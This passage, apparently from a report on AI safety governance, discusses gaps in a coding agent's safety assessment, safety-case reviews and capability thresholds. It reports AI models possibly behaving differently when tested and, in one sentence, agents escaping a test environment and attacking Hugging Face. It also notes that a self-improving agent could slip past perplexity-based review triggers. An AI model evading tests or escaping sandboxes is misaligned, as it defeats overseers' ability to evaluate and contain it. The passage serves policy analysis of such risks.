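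The coding agent's assessment also has a gap under the guidelines, which call for developers to track whether models recognise that they are being tested. The engineers assumed, without checking, that their agent would behave the same way with customers as it did in the 300 test cases.

On the other hand, the September guidelines cover only training, so they would not deal with a memory that becomes dangerous in use. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, describes safety cases as a process the company has introduced, and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and from there to release. In July, OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, and the paper concludes from this that developers should not rely on sandboxes alone. This also applies to the coding agent's isolated machine,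 especially if its engineers switch to a more capable model.

A later proposal shows how hard it is to decide when a new safety case is due. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's leaders want developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to cross a set capability level. They would measure capability mainly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text, along with other evaluations. The Darwin Gödel Machine raised its SWE-bench score from 20% to 50% without changing its language model, so the model's perplexity stayed the same. An improvement like this would not trigger a review unless the other evaluations tested the whole agent.
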